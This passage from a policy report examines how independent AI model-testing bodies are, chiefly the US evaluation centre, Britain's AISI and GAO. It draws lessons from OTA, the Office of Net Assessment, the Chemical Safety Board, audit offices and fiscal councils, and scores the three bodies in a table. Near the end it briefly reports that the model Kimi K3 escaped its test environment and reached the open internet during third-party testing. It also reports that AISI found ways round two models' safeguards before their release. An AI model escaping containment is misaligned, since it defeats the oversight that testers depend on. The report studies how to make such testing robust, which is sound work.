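The committee approved Ueland on 1 December by 8 votes to 7, along party lines. The day before, 540 former GAO employees published a letter asking senators to restart the search with both parties. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, has blocked an attempt to include Ueland in a group of nominees for quick approval. Republicans hope to confirm Ueland before Democrats take control of the Senate in January. If they succeed, he will have the same protections that make any head of GAO hard to remove.

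Support from former employees and a few senators has made this appointment slower and more public, though it cannot guarantee a good one. It had this effect because the job needs a Senate vote. When the Commerce Department replaced Collin Burns at the US centre, his supporters had no Senate vote to delay.

### Relying on a patron

The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment was a warning body that looked decades ahead, comparing America's military strength with that of its rivals. Andrew Marshall ran it under eight presidents, from 1973 until 2015, when he was 93. The office was small, and much of its work was secret. Its influence depended heavily on Marshall's reputation, on successive defence secretaries who valued his advice, and on former staff who had gone on to important jobs.

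This network was strong while it lasted. In 1997 Defense Secretary William Cohen planned to move the office out of the Pentagon to the National Defense University. Marshall's admirers in Congress and the press objected, and Cohen left it where it was.

Marshall's successors did not have the same standing. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, spent years questioning the office's contracts with an outside academic and asking whether it still produced the assessments it was meant to produce. In March 2025 Pete Hegseth ordered the office closed, reassigned its staff and asked for a plan to rebuild it to match his priorities. Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, objected, but Hegseth did not need a vote in Congress. Grassley's criticism may have been fair, and a new secretary is entitled to want different advice. Still, few people outside the Pentagon could judge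 what the country would lose, because they had never seen most of the office's work.

AISI resembles Marshall's office in some ways, despite their different budgets. A Conservative government created it in 2023, and Labour kept it after winning the 2024 election and later gave it more money. But it has no statute, and its influence depends on a prime minister who wants to hear from it. AISI publishes much of its work, which gives it a better chance than Marshall's office had of finding supporters outside the government. These could include hospitals, banks and local councils that use its findings, and opposition MPs if AISI briefs them regularly before they come to power.

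### A body with many defenders

The US Chemical Safety Board investigates explosions and leaks at chemical plants. Like the transport investigators at the NTSB, it can recommend changes but cannot order them. It costs about $14 million a year, less than OTA did. The first Trump administration proposed closing it in four consecutive budgets, but Congress funded it every time. In 2025 the second administration proposed closing it by the end of September 2026, arguing that it duplicated work at the Environmental Protection Agency and the workplace safety regulator. Congress again funded it in the 2026 spending law.

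The board is as small as OTA was and has faced the same charge, so size alone does not explain why OTA closed. One likely difference is that the board has had support from both labor and industry. Workers' unions support it because their members die in the accidents it investigates. The main association of chemical manufacturers has supported it too, because its members can learn from accidents at other companies' plants and the board cannot fine them. Members of Congress with chemical plants in their districts hear from both groups.

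It also has a strong answer to the charge that it duplicates the two regulators' work. They sometimes contribute to an accident by setting weak rules or missing an inspection, so they are badly placed to investigate it alone. OTA could not explain as briefly why GAO or the Congressional Research Service should not do its work.

These supporters have protected the board's budget better than its membership. From May 2020 until December 2021 only one of its five seats was filled, and a backlog of unfinished investigations built up. Unions and companies that lobby appropriators every year may pay less attention to nominations, which get little notice until seats are empty.

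### Why the US centre's supporters achieved so little

By the summer of 2026 the US centre had a more prominent set of supporters than OTA ever had. The House Science Committee unanimously approved the bill to establish the centre in law. Kratsios also supported the idea and told the January hearing that it was an "important part of the larger AI agenda" for the administration, according to MeriTalk. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

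In April, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 25 other organisations wrote to the leaders of the House committee that decides the centre's funding, asking Congress to give more money to NIST and the centre. They argued mainly that this would keep America ahead in AI. The signatories included Carnegie Mellon University, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the software company Workday and a software trade association.

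Yet in early December the centre had no statute, permanent director or budget increase. It had many supporters, but several things weakened their support.

The centre's supporters had different aims. Obernolte and Kratsios hoped for rather different bodies. OpenAI had proposed in March 2025 that companies working voluntarily with a remade centre should get relief from state AI laws, a request that many of the centre's other supporters opposed. Such a coalition can agree that the centre should exist and have more money, but it is much less likely to agree on protecting a particular power, such as the right to publish an embarrassing result about an American model.

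The centre's supporters in Congress also lacked the right powers, because the Science Committee does not control its money. The April letter went to the appropriators, who do control it, but the letter did not specify a sum, and the House's draft bill for 2027 would cut NIST's funding deeply. The proposed authorisation also fell. Obernolte and Lori Trahan's draft of 4 June would have authorised $100 million a year for three years, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*, but the bill that the committee approved later that month authorised $20 million.

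The centre's bill also became tied to a bigger dispute. The same draft would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models, and Saxena reported that this provision attracted the most opposition. Splitting up the draft separated the centre from that dispute, but recombining the pieces for a December vote could bring it back if the ban on state laws is among them. The centre's supporters face a hard choice, because combining bills is often the only way to get a small one to a vote.

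A stopgap budget holds funding at its existing level, which protects GAO from a cut but denies the centre an increase. Supporters of a new body should therefore try to win a large budget early, while ministers and legislators are worried about the technology, because that budget will then continue by default.

Most importantly, the centre's worst losses did not go through Congress. The supporters who could object most easily had little power to stop them, and the most powerful supporter was part of the administration. According to the report Reuters relayed in October, Kratsios was helping to manage the centre from the White House. He could sincerely want more money for it and also want to control it.

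Members of Congress could have done more than write letters. Appropriators can attach conditions to funding, for example by withholding part of the Commerce Secretary's office budget until the centre publishes the eight evaluations that NIST promised for 2027. A senator can delay the department's other nominees, as Tillis has done with Ueland. Both methods have political consequences for the legislator, such as a quarrel with the President or party leaders. Unanimous committee votes are weak evidence of support because they usually have no such consequences.

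The centre also lacked people who would notice its absence. American businesses could use its reports to avoid unsafe models, but there is little sign that they organised to demand more of them after June. Government buyers would be a more dependable group of users. If a department could not buy an AI model without a current test report, a delay at the centre would annoy the department, the company selling the model and the legislators who represent the company's employees, giving each a practical reason to want the centre properly staffed. But they would also want quick approvals, so the centre would still need protection from pressure to pass models without proper tests.

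### Spreading the work across several bodies

One way to reduce the danger of closure is to have several bodies that can test AI. If a government shuts or silences one, the others still have the skills and tools. They can also check one another's results.

The United States is already moving this way without much of a plan. The June 2026 executive order gave classified cyber tests to the NSA and its partners. The June draft of the Great American AI Act would have had the Energy Department, NIST and the National Science Foundation set up shared facilities for evaluating AI systems.

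Spreading AI testing across several offices also lets opponents argue, as Packard did against OTA, that taxpayers shouldn't pay for all of them. The quality of an office's work seldom decides whether it survives. Packard praised OTA while closing it, and GAO survived because it was bigger and had more political allies. If Congress decided in 2028 that the US centre and the NSA overlapped, it would very likely keep the NSA and close the centre, and the public would lose the testers who are more likely to publish.

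Several small bodies can also cost more than one large one. In the earlier budget example, the people who build the tests and run the office cost about $12 million a year. Three bodies that each hired their own would spend $36 million a year before testing any models, and they would compete for the same few specialists. Each might also assume that another was dealing with a dangerous result.

Legislators could avoid much of this by assigning each body a different task in law. The US centre could test models and publish the results, the NSA could handle tests that need classified information, and the Energy Department's laboratories could examine nuclear risks. GAO could repeat a small sample of the tests each year and report to Congress on whether the others were doing them well. The statute should say that this overlap is deliberate and set its size, perhaps a fifth of the tests. Opponents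 could still call it waste, but they would have to argue against a safeguard that Congress had chosen. Sharing test software, as AISI already does by publishing its own, would reduce the cost.

The division of work between bodies should not depend on the executive branch, which can move the work by order, as it did in June 2026. Giving work to a second body strengthens a testing system if the original body keeps its staff, access and right to publish. If it loses them, the work has been transferred. Legislators can tell which has happened by comparing the two bodies' budgets and publications a year later.

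An evaluation body in another country is a further safeguard, because no single legislature can close both it and the domestic ones. AISI kept finding vulnerabilities in American models after the US centre stopped reporting on them. But it answers to British ministers and depends on the companies' consent, and an American senator would have no right to see its results.

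## Checking whether a body is independent

There seems to be no agreed standard for judging the independence of bodies that test AI. National audit offices have had one since the 1970s, and much of it also applies to testing bodies.

### The Lima and Mexico declarations

INTOSAI, the international organisation of national audit offices, adopted its Lima Declaration in 1977. According to the declaration, quoted in INTOSAI's *Independence*, no state institution can be absolutely independent, because each is part of the state, but an audit office should have as much independence as its task requires, written into the constitution and protected by a supreme court. *What is SAI independence*, published by INTOSAI's development arm, IDI, describes financial independence as the office being able to ask parliament directly for its budget and spend it freely.

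In 2007, in the *Mexico Declaration on SAI Independence*, INTOSAI turned these ideas into eight principles:

1. A legal framework that officials apply in practice
2. Secure tenure and legal immunity for the office's head
3. A broad mandate and full discretion in carrying it out
4. Unrestricted access to information
5. The right and the duty to report
6. Freedom to decide what reports contain, when they appear and whether to publish them
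7. Effective follow-up of recommendations
8. Control over its own money and staff

INTOSAI admitted when it set out its independence principles that no audit office met all the detailed provisions. The principles describe an ideal, so failing to meet one provision is weak evidence that a body lacks independence.

### The World Bank's index

The World Bank's *Supreme Audit Institutions Independence Index 2021 Global Synthesis Report* (2021) uses the standards to score audit offices in 118 borrowing countries. World Bank staff assessed the offices between October 2019 and May 2021, giving each one 1, 0.5 or 0 on ten indicators: the legal framework, the appointment of the head, finances, types of audit, day-to-day operations, staffing, mandate, choice of audits, access to information and reporting.

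The average total score was 7.01 out of 10. Only South Africa and the Seychelles scored 10, while 29 countries scored 5.5 or less. Offices scored highest on freedom to choose what to audit (an average of 0.86) and lowest on control over their own budgets (0.49) and staffing (0.50).

Some of the results are hard to believe. Russia, China and Azerbaijan each scored 9 or 9.5, ahead of Chile, India and Jamaica. Assessors were supposed to consider practice as well as law, but laws are much easier to look up. They did not show the audit offices their scores, and they did not judge the quality of the offices' reports or whether anyone acted on them.

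The index covers only the bank's clients, so it leaves out the United States and Britain. Its marking guidance would produce odd results for both, because it gives an office 0 on the legal framework if the constitution does not establish it. GAO would score 0 because the American constitution does not mention it, even though its head is among the best protected officials in Washington.

The World Bank completed a second round in 2023, covering 120 countries, and published a summary without scores, *Supreme Audit Institutions* (2026). Money and staffing were still the weak points. Readers outside the bank cannot tell from the summary whether a particular country has improved.

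### Independence on paper and in practice

IDI instead asks the audit offices themselves. *Strengthening the Independence of Supreme Audit Institutions* (OECD and IDI, 2026) summarises its 2023 survey of 166 offices. The average score fell for the third time in a row, to 73 out of 100, one point lower than in 2020. Fewer than half of the offices said they had full access to information, compared with 70% in 2017. The average share of reports that offices published fell from 77% to 69% in three years. An office may exaggerate its troubles or be afraid to admit them, so these figures have their own bias.

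The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and IDI then asked 50 offices what helped or harmed their independence. Informal factors, such as political habits, relationships and reputation, made up 58% of the helpful factors they named, and legal factors made up 57% of the harmful ones. This suggests that bad laws can do a lot of damage to an office's independence, and that good laws need support from people who respect them.

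Audit offices can also ask IDI for help when somebody threatens their independence. They had reported 48 threats by the end of 2025, according to IDI's *Work Stream Annual Report 2025 Independent SAIs* (2026). Half of the 18 cases that IDI opened between 2018 and 2025 came from Europe, where legal protection is relatively strong. European offices may be more willing to complain.

Research on central banks suggests a simple measure of independence in practice, which is how often a body's leader changes. In 1992 Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti compared the laws of central banks in 72 countries with inflation since 1950. In industrial countries, banks with more legal independence had lower inflation. In developing countries the law made no visible difference, but inflation was higher where governors lost their jobs more often. The economists acknowledged that an obedient governor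 may also stay for a long time. Rapid turnover is therefore stronger evidence against independence than long service is for it. The US centre chose two directors and lost both between April and July 2026.

Chris Hanretty and Christel Koop found in 2013 that regulators with stronger legal independence were also more independent in practice. The general rule of law and the number of politicians able to block a change mattered too.

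### Does independence improve results?

Whether independence leads to good results depends on the kind of body, and nearly all the evidence is correlational. Governments that want honest advice are more likely to create independent advisers, so good results may come from the government's attitude rather than the adviser's independence.

The evidence is weakest for audit offices. The World Bank found a correlation of 0.22 between its 2021 scores for audit office independence and how clean people believed a country's public sector to be, which accounts for only about 5% of the variation between countries. The correlation with open budgets was 0.51 across 64 countries, but open governments may be more willing to tolerate independent auditors. In a later summary, the bank wrote that independence goes with less corruption and better financial management, but gave no figures. Lorenz Blume and Stefan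 Voigt compared up to 40 countries in 2011 and found that an audit office's independence made almost no measurable difference to public finances or government effectiveness.

The evidence on regulators is somewhat better because researchers have followed the same countries over time. John Cubbin and Jon Stern studied electricity in 28 developing countries from 1980 to 2001. They scored each country on whether it had an electricity law, a regulator separate from the ministry, funding from licence fees, and freedom over staff pay. Countries with higher scores built more generating capacity per person, and the gain kept growing for more than ten years. Comparing each country with its own past removes the effect of lasting differences such as geography, but the gain could still have come from a reforming government that improved several things at once.

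Geoff Edwards and Leonard Waverman studied a conflict of interest much like the one in AI testing. Several European governments owned the dominant telephone company while their regulators set the price that rivals paid to connect to it. From 1997 to 2003, state-owned companies in the 15 countries then in the EU tended to get higher prices. The effect was weaker where the regulator was more independent.

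Fiscal councils, which check a government's budget forecasts, are the closest of these to an evaluation body, because they publish findings but cannot enforce them. Jeffrey Frankel studied 33 countries in 2011 and found that official forecasts of the budget balance three years ahead were too optimistic by an average of about 1.5% of GDP. Chile, where independent panels estimate the main assumptions, largely avoided this bias.

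In 2014, Xavier Debrun and Tidiane Kinda, economists at the International Monetary Fund, assembled data on 29 fiscal councils. They found no link between simply having a council and better budgets. Councils that were operationally independent, assessed forecasts and took a visible part in public debate were associated with better budgets. The existence of a council can mean little in practice. After Hungary's fiscal council criticised the government's plans in 2010, parliament removed nearly all of its money and staff, though the country has had a fiscal council ever since.

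The only randomised evidence in this report that independence improves results comes from pollution audits in Gujarat, and it concerns auditors' independence from the firms they audit. That is a good reason to include independence from the tested firms in any index of testing bodies' independence, since INTOSAI and the World Bank were concerned mainly with pressure from governments.

### Scoring the US centre, AISI and GAO

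The World Bank's ten indicators need some changes before they suit a body that tests technology. The version below leaves out "Types of audit", which measures capacity more than independence. It also combines the indicators for mandate and choice of subjects, and accepts an ordinary statute in place of a constitutional provision. Two new indicators, access to the technology itself and freedom from the firms under test, bring the total back to ten.

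A body scores 1 on a freedom if the law protects it and officials respect it. It scores 0.5 if only one of these is true or the protection is partial, and 0 if neither is true. The scores are this reference's own, as of early December 2026, and are not comparable with the World Bank's.

| Freedom | US centre | AISI | GAO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | **0** The Commerce Secretary can move or close it | **0** Ministers moved it in July 2026 without a vote | **1** Only Congress can abolish it or remove its head |
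| Choice of head | **0** The department replaced its own choice within days | **0** No law governs the choice | **0.5** The law provides for a cross-party search, but a senator says the commission never met |
| Money | **0** NIST divides up the money, and the centre has a maximum but no minimum | **0.5** It has a four-year settlement, which ministers can change | **1** Its request reaches Congress unchanged, and it kept its $812 million |
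| Freedom from orders | **0** Former officials say staff now report informally to a White House office | **0.5** It sits in a ministry, but nobody has reported an order to change a finding | **1** The executive branch cannot direct it |
| Staff | **0** The White House reportedly planned to take three senior officials | **0.5** It has recruited widely, without hiring powers of its own in law | **1** It has run its own personnel system since 1980 |
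| Choice of subjects | **0.5** The White House told it to study Chinese models, but it has tested American ones too | **0.5** A minister ruled out bias and free speech, but staff seem to choose the tests | **0.5** Congress's requests and mandates fill most of its programme |
| Access to records | **0** It has no right to a company's documents | **0** It has no right to a company's documents | **0.5** It has a legal right, but agencies ignored requests about DOGE |
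| Publication | **0** Officials halted most of its model reports | **0.5** It names models and gives scores, but ministers can block a report | **0.5** No agency can veto a report, but the Pentagon restricted its F-35 review |
| Access to the technology | **0.5** Companies let it test models by agreement | **0.5** It tested Mythos and Fable before release, by agreement | **0.5** It can examine agencies' systems but not a company's unreleased model |
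| Freedom from the tested firms | **0.5** Taxes pay for it, but its duties include defending American firms against foreign rules | **0.5** Taxes pay for its tests, but Amazon and Anthropic back its grant programme | **1** Congress pays for it, and it needs no company's goodwill |
| **Total** | **1.5** | **3.5** | **7.5** |

#### Where a fair reader could disagree

GAO could score 1 for publication, because it releases nearly all its reports in full, and 1 for the choice of its head, because the World Bank accepts legislative confirmation as proof of a transparent appointment. The US centre could score 0.5 for publication because of the Kimi K3 assessment it issued with AISI in July. A stricter marker could give AISI 0 for freedom from orders, because the bank gives 0 wherever the executive has formal power to interfere, even if it has never used that power. None of these changes would affect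 the ranking of the three bodies.

Changing the rule would matter more. The World Bank usually gives no credit for good practice without a legal right behind it. Under that rule, AISI and the US centre would both score about 0, and GAO would keep its 7.5. The strict rule correctly reflects how quickly AISI could lose its freedoms, but it hides a difference between AISI and the US centre that is visible in what they publish.

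The totals also treat every freedom as equally important. A body could score 9 and still be useless if its only 0 were for publication. Looking at a body's lowest marks and scoring it again after a year is more informative than ranking bodies by their totals. In September 2025, when the US centre was still publishing its own evaluations and nobody had reported interference, it would have scored 2.5 on this scale. It has lost only one point since then because it had almost no legal protection to lose.

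The table measures a body's independence but not its influence. In the House of Lords debate *Artificial Intelligence*, a peer said that AISI had found ways round the safeguards of Mythos and Fable before their launch, and that Anthropic had released the model anyway. The minister confirmed that AISI had tested both. Greater independence would not have changed that outcome, which depended on whether anyone had the power to delay the release. INTOSAI counts follow-up as part of independence, but scoring it separately makes it easier to see whether a body lacks independence or influence.

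### Who checks the checker

A body that nobody checks can use its independence to hide poor work. The *SAI independence checklist* from PASAI, the Pacific association of audit offices, advises members to offer full accountability for their resources in return for more freedom. This exchange need not reduce the quality of the work. In a 2018 study of competition authorities in OECD countries, Koop and Hanretty found that legal independence was associated with higher-rated decisions, while formal accountability made no significant difference either way.

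But every check gives somebody a chance to interfere, and the risk varies with the kind of check.

#### Audits of the accounts

Auditing a body's accounts is the safest check, because auditors can examine receipts and contracts without interfering with its findings. A private accounting firm audits GAO's accounts every year. In Britain, the commission of MPs that examines the National Audit Office's budget also appoints the office's auditor. AISI and the US centre do not have to publish their own audited accounts because they are units of larger bodies, so an outsider cannot easily tell how much of the US centre's $10 million goes on testing.

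An accounts audit threatens a body's independence if the auditor judges whether a particular study was worth its cost, because an official who disliked the study would almost always say it was not.

#### Peer review

Peer reviewers examine whether a body's methods are sound. Outside auditors, for example, review GAO's quality controls every three years. AISI and the US centre could review each other, and their joint work on Kimi K3 shows that they can cooperate. But their staffs know each other and may hold back criticism. A panel with members from other fields, such as aviation safety or drug trials, would be less swayed by personal ties but would take longer to understand the tests.

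Reviews can threaten a body's independence, depending on who picks the reviewers and what follows from a bad review. Ukraine's law on its anti-corruption bureau made a negative external audit one of the few grounds for dismissing the bureau's head. In 2017, parliament deadlocked over whom to appoint as one of the three auditors, since the choice could decide the head's future. A testing body's reviews should therefore follow a fixed timetable, so that no minister can order one just after an embarrassing report, and a bad review should lead to a published improvement plan instead of automatic dismissal.

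#### Publishing methods

Outsiders can check a result only if they know how the testers got it. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* notes that the US centre has revealed little about how it evaluates models. AISI publishes some of its test software, so outsiders can find faults in it. According to Khanna, Kimi K3 escaped its test environment and reached the open internet during a third party's tests in August 2026. The third party was apparently using AISI's published tests. The escape was embarrassing, but groups that run such tests now know to build a stronger barrier.

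Demands for openness can be used to weaken a body. In 2018 the US Environmental Protection Agency proposed, in the name of transparency, to limit its use of studies whose underlying data were not public. The limit would have covered important research on air pollution that relied on confidential medical records. A court threw out the final version in 2021. An AI company could similarly demand to see every test question before it accepts a result, but disclosing the questions would spoil them for later tests. Independent reviewers should see the secret material, and the public should see the method and enough examples to understand it.

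#### Admitting errors

AISI itself disclosed the incident during its cyber test in August. It asks companies to report such incidents, so it could hardly have withheld its own. In a statement to Parliament, the AI minister listed AISI's incident alongside those at OpenAI and Anthropic (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial intelligence update*).

Whether a body admits its errors is the check that opponents can most easily exploit. On the day President Trump dismissed Erika McEntarfer, the Bureau of Labor Statistics had cut its estimates for the previous two months by a total of 258,000 jobs. The bureau routinely revises its figures as more employers reply, but Trump cited the revisions as evidence of rigging. A testing body can protect itself a little by publishing corrections on a regular schedule from its first year, along with its usual error rate, so that readers can tell routine corrections from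 unusually large ones.

#### Questions from legislators

Legislators can question the head of a body in public without a special law, but only if the body turns up. In July 2026 a Commons committee asked to meet AISI, and the request went unconfirmed for almost two months, according to a letter from the Business and Trade Committee (2026) to the institute's director, Henry de Zoete. AISI gave evidence in October. That summer's reorganisation may explain the delay, but an institute that wants Parliament to defend it risks losing that support if such delays become common.

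Legislators can misuse hearings by summoning the junior staff behind a report or demanding so many documents that testing stops. A statute could require the director to appear twice a year and let the director answer for the staff. Members could then ask why a test took so long or cost so much, but the director could refuse to change the result.
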